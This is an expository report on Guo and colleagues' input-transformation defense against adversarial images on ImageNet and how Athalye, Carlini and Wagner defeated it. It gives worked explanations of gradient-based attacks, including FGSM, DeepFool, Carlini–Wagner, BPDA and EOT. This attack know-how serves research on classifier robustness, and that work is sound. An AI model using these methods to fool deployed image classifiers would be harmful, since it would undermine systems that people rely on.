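# Guo et al.'s input-transformation defense against adversarial images, and how it was broken

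## Adversarial images and the attacker's use of gradients

An adversarial image is one that has been slightly and deliberately changed to make an image-labeling program mislabel it. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) proposed processing every image before it reaches the labeling program, to try to remove the change. The paper appeared in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Within months, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) had cut the accuracy of the strongest version of the defense to 0% in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They argued that the defense hid the gradients attackers use to find adversarial images but didn't fix the underlying weakness. Understanding the dispute requires knowing how attackers find these images and what a tester lets them know beforehand.

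### Classifiers and adversarial images

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label. Guo and colleagues worked with ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 test photographs in 1,000 classes. Their main classifier was ResNet-50, a neural network that labels about 76% of unaltered test photographs correctly. Its input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. These numbers pass through a chain of layers, each computing a fairly simple function of the previous layer's output. Near the end, the network produces a raw score, called a logit, for every class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier returns the most probable class.

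Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss ℓ(x, y), a number that is large when the network gives the true label y of image x a low probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They altered a set of varied photographs until AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier, labeled every one of them "ostrich". Over 64 images, the average change was about 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 steps in 8-bit color. Random noise is far less effective. In a test on handwritten digits, the classifier was still right 51%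 of the time under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the large effect of small perturbations to the number of pixels in an image. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m, shifting every input by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε·m·n. With 150,528 inputs, an m of 0.01 and an ε of 1/255, the smallest step that 8-bit color can record, the sum rises by about 5.9. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically move the sum by about 0.015. The paper argues that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity.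 Researchers were still studying the phenomenon in 2026, in papers such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance. The two differ widely on ImageNet, where many classes are similar and an untargeted attack may only change the label from German shepherd to Doberman. Guo and colleagues tested their defense only against untargeted attacks. On ImageNet, Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks, which are harder to carry out, and chose the target labels at random. Resisting untargeted attacks is the stronger claim for a defense, because every wrong label counts as a failure.

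### What a gradient tells the attacker

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓℓ, is a list with one entry for each of the image's 150,528 values. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. To increase the loss, the attacker raises values with positive entries and lowers those with negative ones. The larger the entry's magnitude, the more strongly the value affects the loss. An attacker without gradients could get roughly the same list by changing one value at a time slightly and rerunning the network, but this would take about 150,000 runs per photograph. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in a single backward pass.

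Backpropagation is the chain rule of calculus, one layer at a time. For a network whose steps are f₁, f₂ and so on up to f_L, the derivative of the loss with respect to the image is a product with one factor per step:

∂ℓ/∂x = ∂ℓ/∂f_L · ∂f_L/∂f_(L−1) · … · ∂f₂/∂f₁ · ∂f₁/∂x

The chain rule computes the gradient as a product of the derivatives of each step. If any step has no derivative, the product is undefined, and if any step's derivative is zero, the product is zero whatever the other layers' derivatives are.

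Suppose, for example, that a defense rounds every pixel value to one of 16 evenly spaced levels before the classifier sees it. Values of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.63 all become 0.60, so a small change within that range doesn't affect the classifier's input. The derivative of the rounding step is zero except where the output jumps to the next level, where it is undefined. Backpropagation through this step therefore gives the attacker only zeros. Yet the classifier may still mislabel a nearby image in which enough pixels have crossed to the next level.

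Carlini and Wagner (2016) ran into the same problem while building an attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. When their search pushed a pixel value well past the permitted maximum, clipping made the derivative zero, so gradient descent could not detect that a lower value might help. Two years later, they and Athalye called it "obfuscated gradients" when a defense's design causes this problem for an attacker.

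### The four standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses one backward pass and one step:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓℓ(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero entry moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change that kept every value within ε of the original could do more damage. Real networks are only roughly linear, but the step is effective all the same: with ε at 0.25, one network mislabeled 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits. (That is a large ε, though digits in near black and white stay readable under it.)

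Three other attacks recur in the dispute. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the sign step many times at a small size, clipping after each round so that no value strayed more than ε from the original. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary of that linear version, and repeats until the label changes. The L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner, in its untargeted form, uses an optimizer to find the image x' that minimizes

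‖x − x'‖₂² + λ·max(−κ, Z(x')_c − max over k≠c of Z(x')_k),

where the first term keeps the change small, the second rewards pushing the logit Z of the original label c below that of its strongest rival, λ balances the two, and κ sets how far below is enough.

All four attacks differentiate through the network back to the pixels. A defense that zeroes the gradient will therefore stop all of them if the attacker runs them unmodified, so four failed attacks are much weaker evidence of robustness than they seem.

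### Measuring the perturbation

The perturbation is the change that the attacker adds to the original image, and anyone claiming robustness has to say how large a perturbation the claim covers. Researchers mostly use one of three measures of size. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, which the fast gradient sign method limits to ε. L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. L0 is the number of changed pixels. None matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner conceded while using all three.

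Guo and colleagues reported their results in normalized L2-dissimilarity, which is the Euclidean length of the perturbation divided by that of the original image, averaged over test images.

(1/N) · Σ ‖xₙ − x'ₙ‖₂ / ‖xₙ‖₂

The dissimilarity is easy to convert into pixel values. If an image has n values with a root-mean-square of 0.5, and every value changes by 0.03 (about 8 of the 255 color steps), the perturbation has length 0.03·√n and the image has length 0.5·√n, so the dissimilarity is 0.03/0.5 = 0.06. For the same image, a dissimilarity of 0.01 means a root-mean-square change of 0.005, little more than one color step. The same change produces a larger dissimilarity in a darker image. Guo et al. give an example with an ε of 0.03 and a dissimilarity of 0.075, which would fit an image with a root-mean-square of 0.4 if every value moved by the full 0.03.

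Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used the same ratio earlier. Against GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, DeepFool needed an average dissimilarity of only 0.0019, while the fast gradient sign method needed 0.047 to fool the network on 90% of the images. Guo and colleagues ran several of their main comparisons at 0.06, about thirty times what DeepFool needed against the undefended network. Larger perturbations make the test harder, provided the attack is also aimed at the defended system.

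### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what the attacker knows, may do and may change. In this report, a white-box attacker knows both the model and the defense. If the defense makes random choices, this attacker knows their probabilities but not their outcomes in advance. A gray-box attacker knows the model, including its parameters, but not the defense. A black-box attacker does not know the model's parameters.

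Black-box attacks are possible because adversarial images transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found that images made to fool one network often fool another, even one trained on entirely different pictures. An attacker can therefore use the gradients of a substitute network to make an adversarial image, then try it on the target. Kurakin and colleagues did this to a phone app. The app recognized a printed photograph of a washer but mislabeled printed adversarial versions, which they had made without access to the app's model.

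Papers use "white-box" and "gray-box" differently, and sometimes one paper uses them in two ways. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes an adversary who uses "white-box attack techniques" but does not know that a defense exists, which is gray-box in the sense above. Guo and colleagues labeled an experiment gray-box, then called three of their transformations "fairly robust defenses in the white-box setting". In their advice on threat models, Athalye and colleagues dropped these labels in favor of stating whether the attacker can see the architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data and test-time randomness, and whether the attacker can query the model.

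Kerckhoffs's principle, named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote on military cryptography in 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. Guo and colleagues cited the principle against defenses that assume a particular kind of attack, since an adversary who learns of the assumption can attack some other way. They wanted their own defense to withstand an informed adversary too. A gray-box test cannot show that it does, because a gray-box attacker does not know the defense's design.

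### Defenses in 2017

Some defenders changed the classifier. In adversarial training, the network learns from adversarial images generated during training. Goodfellow and colleagues had used it to cut the error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, and Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, strengthened it by training against an iterated attack. Others tried to clean the image. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, tested JPEG compression on a classifier that was 58% accurate on clean images. Compression raised accuracy from 23% to 48% when the attack had moved each value by 1/255, but only from 9% to 17% at 10/255, and they called it "far from a solution". Xu and colleagues reduced color depth to 4 bits per channel, the 16 levels of the rounding example.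 Average accuracy under nine ImageNet attacks rose from about 3% to 52%, but against the fast gradient sign method it rose only from 1% to 5%. They advised against relying on color reduction alone, because an attacker who knows about the rounding can place pixel values right beside a threshold and push them across it.

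## The case for transforming the image first

Guo and colleagues thought that earlier image-cleaning defenses, such as JPEG compression, had disappointed because they were too simple to remove enough of the perturbation. They looked for a transformation that would remove more of it while leaving enough of the picture to classify, and that would still work if the attacker knew something about the defense. If h is the classifier and g is the transformation, the defended system labels an image x as h(g(x)). The same g can go in front of any classifier, and it can be designed without guessing which attack will be used.

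Guo and colleagues tried five transformations. Cropping, color reduction and JPEG compression were familiar and served as baselines. The team had the most hope for total variation minimization (TVM) and image quilting, which rebuild the whole image.

### Cropping, color reduction and JPEG compression

The cropping defense takes 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from the 224-by-224 photograph, enlarges each to full size, and averages the classifier's predictions over them. Each square covers about 16% of the photograph. An attacker fits the change at each pixel to the way the network responds at that position and scale, so moving and magnifying the picture makes the change less effective. Averaging also helps, because correct predictions on some crops can outweigh wrong predictions on others.

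Guo and colleagues reduced images to 3 bits per color channel, which leaves eight levels spaced about 36 steps apart on the usual 0–255 scale. If an attacker shifts a value by 8 steps, rounding usually removes the change by sending the value to the same level as before. But roughly one value in five is close enough to a threshold to cross it, and rounding then turns the 8-step change into a 36-step one. Rounding therefore erases most of the individual changes, but not necessarily their combined effect.

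JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually rounding the fine ones most. Much of a small perturbation is fine detail, so the rounding removes some of it. Guo and colleagues compressed images at quality 75 out of 100. Researchers still use 3-bit color and quality-75 JPEG as baselines, for example in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026).

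Strong compression can work well against an attacker who doesn't expect it. *DRIFT* (2026) describes an attack on models that control robots from camera images. At JPEG quality 75 and above, the attack still succeeded 75–100% of the time on two of four sets of simulated tasks. At a quality of about 50 or lower, its success rate fell to 12% or less on three of the four. When the attacker accounted for the compression, success at quality 50 rose from 2% to 28.7%, still well below the rate without compression.

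### Total variation minimization

TVM throws away a random half of the image's values and fills the gaps with the "simplest" picture that fits the rest. For each of the 150,528 color values, the defense in effect flips a coin, X, and keeps the value if X = 1. It then looks for the image z that minimizes

‖X ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z),

where x is the incoming image, attacked or not, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The formula printed in the paper has 1 − X where this one has X, but the text describes keeping the values with X = 1, and the code that Guo and colleagues released does the same. (With half the values dropped, the two versions are statistically identical anyway.)

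The first term makes z match the values that the defense kept. The second, total variation, measures how much z changes from each pixel to the next:

TV(z) = Σₖ [ Σᵢ ‖z(i,:,k) − z(i−1,:,k)‖₂ + Σⱼ ‖z(:,j,k) − z(:,j−1,k)‖₂ ]

For each color channel k, this adds up the Euclidean lengths of the differences between each row of pixels and the row before it, then does the same for the columns. The weight λ, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.03, controls the tradeoff between fidelity and smoothness.

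Suppose that a patch of plain sky has the value 0.60, and an attacker shifts its pixels alternately up and down by 0.03. Neighboring pixels now differ by 0.06, which raises the total variation. Flattening the patch back to 0.60 removes this penalty, and z then misses each kept value by only 0.03. Smoothing away the edge of a roof against the sky, by contrast, would make z miss many kept values by a wide margin. Where the defense dropped a value, the first term has no effect, and the solver fills the gap from its surroundings.

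The objective is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Guo and colleagues used a fast method called split Bregman. In their example image, the perturbation almost vanished from the smooth background. TVM also altered the textured parts of the picture, but Guo and colleagues expected this to do limited harm because nobody had designed those alterations to fool the classifier.

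### Image quilting

Quilting discards all the attacker's pixels. Alexei Efros and William Freeman introduced the technique in 2001 to synthesize images from small pieces of other images. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels, chosen at random from ImageNet's training photographs. The defense replaces each patch of the incoming image with one of the most similar patches in this collection. Neighboring patches overlap, and a graph-cut algorithm chooses the least visible seam between them. The defense always used the most similar patch in the first two experiments and picked at random among the ten most similar in the later ones.

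Every pixel of the quilt comes from a clean photograph, and clean patches are unlikely to contain the odd structures found in adversarial images. The attacker still has some influence because the lookup starts from the perturbed pixels, but a perturbation can only affect the result by changing which clean patches are nearest. If it is too small to change any lookup, it has no effect.

Quilting makes the picture visibly coarser and takes a lot of computation. It was too slow to run during training, so Guo and colleagues prepared the quilted training images in advance. They also noticed that quilting seemed to suppress perturbations better in textured regions, whereas TVM worked best on smooth backgrounds, which gave them a reason to combine the two.

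### Results on ImageNet

Guo and colleagues ran the four standard attacks at a range of perturbation sizes. They allowed 10 steps for the iterated sign method, 5 for DeepFool and 100 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. They then scaled up the finished Carlini–Wagner perturbations to the size they wanted. The attacker's access to the classifier varied between experiments, but the attacker never knew the transformation.

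The first experiment tested gray-box attacks, in which the attacker had the network that would classify the images, an ordinary ResNet-50, but didn't know that the images would be transformed first. Without a defense, the fast gradient sign method succeeded 80–90% of the time, and the other attacks almost always did. With cropping, the network labeled 40–60% of the attacked photographs correctly, and with TVM or quilting, 30–40%. The best possible result for any defense was 76%, the network's accuracy on unaltered photographs. Accuracy with quilting hardly fell as the perturbations grew, but it was low to begin with because quilting also made clean photographs much harder for the network to recognize.

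Cropping had an unfair advantage here. The network's training data included randomly cropped and rescaled photographs, as is standard, but no quilted ones. Some of the errors under quilting and TVM might therefore have come from the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than from surviving perturbations.

To separate the two causes, Guo and colleagues trained new ResNet-50 networks on transformed photographs and tested them on the same adversarial images as before. The attacker had access to the old network but not the new one, so this was a black-box attack. Accuracy rose sharply with every transformation. Quilting did best against strong attacks, stopping 80–90% of them even at a dissimilarity near 0.08. This is good evidence that many of the earlier errors arose because the old network was unfamiliar with transformed images, although the switch to a black-box attack had also made the attacker's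 task harder.

A third experiment, also black-box, combined the defenses by averaging their predictions. The prediction for the quilted image got half the weight, and the predictions for ten TVM reconstructions, each made from a new random selection of pixels, shared the other half. The most complete version also averaged over ten random crops. Combining defenses added one or two percentage points of accuracy, and switching to a network with a different architecture from the one attacked added another two or three. The best system, which used the Inception-v4 network, labeled about 71% of photographs correctly under each of the four attacks, compared with 75% under no attack. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that part of this success may reflect Inception-v4's higher accuracy on ordinary photographs.

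In the fourth experiment, the attacker now had the retrained network and made new adversarial images against it, still without knowing the transformation. Color reduction and JPEG compression were weak defenses. Cropping, TVM and quilting did better, and with them the network labeled up to 50% of the attacked photographs correctly.

At a dissimilarity of 0.06, a retrained ResNet-50 with quilting correctly classified 64–66% of attacked photographs when the attacker lacked its parameters, and 31–40% when the attacker had them. Much of the protection in the black-box experiments therefore came from keeping the network secret. Even so, 31–40% is far better than an undefended network's accuracy, and the attacker in this test had access to everything except the transformation.

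### Comparison with ensemble adversarial training

Guo and colleagues compared their defense with one that was then among the best available for ImageNet. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) trained a network partly on adversarial images made against other, fixed networks. They had found that a network trained on one-step attacks against itself can learn to make those attacks weaker instead of learning to resist strong ones. The network being trained can't affect the strength of images made against fixed outside networks. One of their networks won the first round of a 2017 competition on defenses.

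Guo and colleagues attacked this network and their own retrained ones at a dissimilarity of 0.06. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each defense labeled correctly.

| Defense | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Iterated sign method | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.41 | 49.52 | 43.89 | 44.92 | 41.06 |
| TVM | 66.29 | 31.37 | 40.99 | 44.69 | 48.41 |
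| Quilting | 69.66 | 39.55 | 33.22 | 34.54 | 30.51 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.30 | 69.15 | 5.07 | 1.84 | 22.23 |

Ensemble adversarial training was clearly more accurate than the transformations against the fast gradient sign method, the attack used to make its training images, but less accurate than every transformation against the other three attacks. Against DeepFool, it classified 1.84% of the photographs correctly, compared with 35% to 45% for the single transformations and 51.51% for cropping, TVM and quilting combined.

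Guo and colleagues pointed out that the comparison was uneven in two ways. The adversarially trained network had the benefit of seeing one of the attacks during training, but nothing about it was hidden from the attacker, who didn't know the transformations. I expect that hiding the transformations mattered more, because quilting lost so much accuracy when the attacker gained only the network's parameters. Tramèr and colleagues had also designed their method mainly for black-box attackers, which they called a more tractable goal than white-box security, so their network faced a harder test than it was built for.

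Oddly, TVM did worst against the fast gradient sign method, the simplest of the four attacks, and best against Carlini–Wagner, one of the strongest. This is probably because the attacker was targeting a system without the transformation. Tramèr and colleagues noted that iterated attacks do more damage than one-step attacks to the network they target but transfer less well to other networks. An unknown transformation may have a similar effect, because an iterated attack tunes the image closely to a system slightly different from the real one.

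The transformations also reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. Used individually, they left a ResNet-50 with 65–70% accuracy on clean photographs, compared with 76% for the ordinary network. Combining all three raised this to 72% but required running the network many times for each photograph. The adversarially trained network scored 80% on clean photographs, though it had a different and more accurate architecture.

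### The argument for non-differentiable, random defenses

Guo and colleagues concluded that the most important property of a transformation in practice is whether an attacker can build it into the attack. They gave median filtering as an example of a weak defense. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, which removes isolated changes. But backpropagation works through the filter, so an attacker can treat it as one more layer of the network and run any of the four attacks on the whole system. JPEG compression turned out to have a similar weakness. It involves rounding, which is not differentiable, but *Keep It Real* (2025) recounts that Shin and Song bypassed the defense entirely by making the compression differentiable.

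TVM and quilting looked much harder to include in an attack. TVM outputs the solution to an optimization problem that changes with every random selection of pixels, so an attacker has no simple formula to differentiate. Quilting chooses a patch from a list, and such a choice, like rounding, has no useful derivative. Guo and colleagues considered that an attacker might replace the choice with a smooth approximation, a known trick for discrete steps in neural networks, but they thought the graph cuts between patches would make this difficult.

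The other half of the argument was that the transformation could be random. An attacker facing a fixed transformation needs an image that still fools the classifier after that transformation. If the transformation is random, the same image has to work for the whole range of versions the classifier might receive. TVM can select its pixels in 2^150,528 ways. Quilting a photograph takes 5,329 patches if neighboring patches overlap by two pixels, the default in the released function, so choosing each patch from ten candidates allows 10^5,329 quilts. These counts exaggerate the difficulty, since most of the versions look much alike, but an attacker clearly can't try them all.

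Guo and colleagues thought their gray-box results showed that randomness was "particularly crucial", because the three random transformations had beaten the two fixed ones. That is suggestive, but the transformations differ in many other ways. Quilting replaces every pixel, for example, while JPEG at quality 75 barely alters the picture. The researchers did not run a gray-box test of one transformation with and without its random step on the same network. The tests provide even less evidence about differentiability, because an attacker who doesn't know about the transformation computes gradients through the classifier alone, and would get the same gradients if the transformation were perfectly smooth. The experiments measured how well each transformation removes a perturbation that wasn't designed to survive it. Guo and colleagues relied on reasoning to argue that the transformations would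 also resist a better-informed attacker.

The same reasoning led Guo and colleagues to rate adversarial training below their own defenses. An adversarially trained network is still differentiable from end to end, so the standard attacks apply to it directly. They also objected that adversarial training concentrates on a particular attack, as the fall from 69% to 2% in their comparison seemed to confirm. The transformations had given fairly similar protection against all four attacks. They planned to combine the two approaches, and expected their idea to apply to speech recognition too, where a defense could rebuild a recording's spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, from patches of clean spectrograms.

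Guo et al. also planned to study attacks designed to get around their transformations. They published their code and several of the retrained networks, which let other researchers try such attacks, and Athalye and colleagues soon succeeded.

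## The case that only the gradients were hidden

Guo and colleagues reasoned that an attacker could not build TVM or quilting into an attack, because both lack a usable derivative and involve random choices. Athalye and colleagues answered that an attacker needs only a direction that works on average, which can be found without the exact derivative or advance knowledge of the random choices. They used two short methods to find one.

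### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a defense leaves attackers without useful gradients. A network can learn to mask its gradients by accident during training, as Tramèr and colleagues found in networks that weakened the attacks they trained on. Athalye and colleagues reserved the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses whose design makes masking unavoidable, and distinguished three kinds.

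- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. Rounding produces them, and so can numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from random choices made at test time. A gradient computed for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as a defense that repeatedly feeds a network's output back into it. If each of 100 steps contributes a factor of 0.9 to the chain rule's product, the gradient shrinks to about 0.00003 of its size, and if each contributes 1.1, it grows nearly 14,000-fold.

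Cropping produces only stochastic gradients, since cutting out a square and enlarging it is differentiable. Color reduction and JPEG compression are deterministic, but their rounding shatters the gradient. TVM and quilting produce both shattered and stochastic gradients, although quilting is deterministic if it always takes the most similar patch.

### Getting past a step without a derivative

The method for shattered gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Let s(u) be the score that the attacker wants to raise when the network receives the image u, for example the log-probability of a chosen wrong label. With the transformation g in front, the score is s(g(x)), and the chain rule gives

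∇ₓ s(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇s(g(x)),

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of g's outputs with respect to its inputs. The other factor, ∇s(g(x)), is the ordinary gradient of the network, computed at the transformed image. Backpropagation supplies it without difficulty, so J is the only obstacle.

A useful transformation has to keep the picture recognizable, which means that g(x) ≈ x. If g(x) were exactly x, J would be the identity matrix. BPDA puts the identity in J's place:

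∇ₓ s(g(x)) ≈ ∇s(u), computed at u = g(x).

The attacker transforms the image as the defender would, backpropagates from the score to the transformed image, and applies the resulting gradient to the untransformed image. The attacker repeats these steps without ever differentiating the transformation.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.48, 0.52), and a defense g reduces color to 3 bits by rounding each value to the nearest multiple of 1/7. The rounded image is (3/7, 4/7). The classifier computes the score g(x₁) − g(x₂) and returns one label if it is positive and another if it is negative. Here the score is −1/7. The true gradient is zero, as it usually is with rounding, so an ordinary gradient attack never changes the image. If the attacker replaces rounding with the identity function when computing the gradient, the result is (1, −1), which means that raising the first pixel and lowering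 the second should increase the score. Moving each pixel by 0.03 in that direction gives (0.51, 0.49), which rounds to (4/7, 3/7). The score is now +1/7 and the label has changed.

The stand-in's derivative is wrong at every point. At 0.48, for example, the derivative of rounding is 0, but BPDA uses 1. Over longer distances the stand-in is about right, because raising a pixel by 1/7 always raises its rounded value by 1/7. The method also works with steps too small to cross a threshold. In the example, a first step of 0.01 would leave the score at −1/7, but the approximate gradient would still be (1, −1), and the third such step would flip the label. Athalye and colleagues relied on this averaging over many steps to offset the error in each one.

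The attack depends on running the real transformation in the forward pass. If the attacker replaced it with the identity in both directions, the gradient would be ∇s(x), the gradient of the undefended network at the untransformed image. Guo and colleagues' gray-box attacker used this gradient. The gradients in the failed and successful attacks therefore differ only in whether the attacker computes them at x or at g(x). Athalye and colleagues found that with other defenses, too, using the stand-in in both directions made the attack many times weaker or useless.

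The identity is the simplest stand-in, and researchers already used it to train networks with discrete steps, calling it the "straight-through estimator". BPDA also works on steps whose output looks nothing like their input, if the attacker can find a smooth function that approximates the step. Thermometer encoding, another defense from ICLR 2018, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp on the backward pass. The defense's designers had measured 50% accuracy under an attack they wrote for it, and BPDA reduced this to 0% at the same perturbation size.

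### Averaging over random draws

Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, deals with randomness. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) originally developed it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make adversarial objects that would fool a classifier from many angles and in different light. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, and an ImageNet classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. In a simulated test on 1,000 ordinary images, they applied random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, noise and changes of brightness. On average, the classifier returned the attacker's chosen label for 96.4% of the random versions of an image. An attacker faces the same mathematical problem whether the randomness comes from a camera's changing viewpoint or a defender's random crop.

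If the defense applies a transformation t drawn at random from a known distribution, the attacker tries to raise the average score E[s(t(x))]. An average is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

∇E[s(t(x))] = E[∇s(t(x))].

The attacker can estimate the right-hand side by drawing a few transformations, computing a gradient for each and averaging the gradients. Drawing new transformations at every step keeps the perturbation from fitting one particular set.

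Suppose two draws are equally likely, and the score's gradient is (3, −2) under the first and (−2, 3) under the second. To a first approximation, a small step of size η along a direction d changes a score by η times the dot product of d with that score's gradient. A step along (3, −2) raises the first score by 13η and lowers the second by 12η, so the attacker's gain under one draw is nearly cancelled by the loss under the other. The average of the two gradients is (0.5, 0.5), and a step along it raises both scores by 0.5η. This step is also much shorter. For a perturbation of the same length, following the average raises the mean score about five times as much as following the first gradient.

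This is why Guo and colleagues' enormous numbers of possible reconstructions offered less protection than they seemed to. The error in the attacker's average depends on how much the gradients vary between draws and how many draws the attacker takes, but hardly at all on how many draws are possible. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. Athalye and colleagues found ten draws per step enough against a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network.

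Randomness still makes the attack harder. Athalye and Engstrom's team noted that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, because one image has to work under all of them. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) measured the added difficulty by running BPDA and EOT on 100 ImageNet photographs with random target labels. Against defenses without randomness, the attack needed fewer than 20 steps to give the target label a probability of 0.8. Against random cropping, it took about 20 to 50 steps, depending on crop size, to reach even 0.6. The random defenses also required larger changes to the image. Guo and colleagues were therefore right that a random defense is harder to attack than a fixed one, but whether it protects the model depends on how large a perturbation the attacker may use.

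### The attack on the five transformations

Athalye and colleagues matched the method to the transformation. They attacked cropping with EOT alone, differentiating through each random crop. For color reduction and JPEG compression, they used BPDA with the identity as the stand-in. They used the same stand-in for TVM and quilting, where the attacker also has to cope with randomness. The two methods combine easily: the attacker runs the transformation k times, obtains k different images g₁(x), …, g_k(x), and averages the network's gradients at all of them,

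(1/k) · Σᵢ ∇s(gᵢ(x)).

Even with k = 1, an attack that reruns the random transformation at every step averages over draws across its steps. In the two-draw example, a step along (3, −2) followed by one along (−2, 3) adds up to (1, 1), which points in the same direction as the average.

Athalye and colleagues ran these targeted, white-box attacks on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and a standard InceptionV3 network, which labels 78.0% of unaltered photographs correctly. They first confirmed that the defenses worked about as well on this network as Guo and colleagues had reported. Under the original attacks, the strongest transformations had kept accuracy above 60% at a normalized L2-dissimilarity of 0.01, the smallest Guo and colleagues had considered. At the same dissimilarity, the new attack reduced the accuracy of the strongest defense to 0%.

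The paper's text gives the root-mean-square size of this perturbation as 0.05 in pixel values, but its table of results gives 0.005. The table must be right, because at a dissimilarity of 0.01, a change of 0.05 would require an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 5, which is impossible when no pixel value exceeds 1. For an image with a root-mean-square of 0.5, the change would be 0.005. The attack therefore succeeded with a typical change of little more than one of the 255 color steps, and with a sixth of the dissimilarity that Guo and colleagues used in their main comparisons.

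Athalye and colleagues broke each transformation separately, leaving out the combination of cropping, TVM and quilting that had done best against several of the original attacks. In the slides for their talk on the paper, they conceded this point about multi-part defenses in general, but replied that several weak defenses rarely make a strong one unless there is reason to think they cover each other's weaknesses. Guo and colleagues had such a reason, since TVM and quilting seemed to suit different parts of a picture. But their combination averages predictions, and an attacker can average the corresponding gradients, so it adds no new obstacle in principle.

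The choice of network also differs. Guo and colleagues got their best results from networks retrained on transformed photographs. Retraining changes a network's weights but leaves it just as differentiable, so BPDA and EOT still apply unchanged, though retraining might alter how large a perturbation the attacker needs.

### Other defenses from the same conference

ICLR 2018 accepted 13 papers on defenses. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without proving it, and concluded that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. The table lists the seven, followed by the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, which did not obfuscate its gradients. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

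| Defense | Gradients | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | Shattered, stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Detection by distance to neighboring examples | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Random switching-off of network units | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
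| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Usable | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

Against Guo et al.'s transformations and Defense-GAN, the attacker was limited to a root-mean-square change of about 0.005. Against the other defenses, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031, about 8 color steps.

Random resizing and padding, by Cihang Xie and colleagues, provides a cleaner test of randomness than TVM or quilting because every step is differentiable. The defense enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel-wide frame, which gives 12,528 possible outcomes. Xie and colleagues had tried attacking a small, fixed set of these outcomes at once, which left the network with 32.8% accuracy, and they described an attack over a larger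 set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the earlier attack had fitted its perturbations only to the fixed set. EOT, which drew new outcomes throughout the attack, reduced accuracy to 0.0%. An attack counted as successful only if the network mislabeled the image in ten tries out of ten, a rule that favored the defender.

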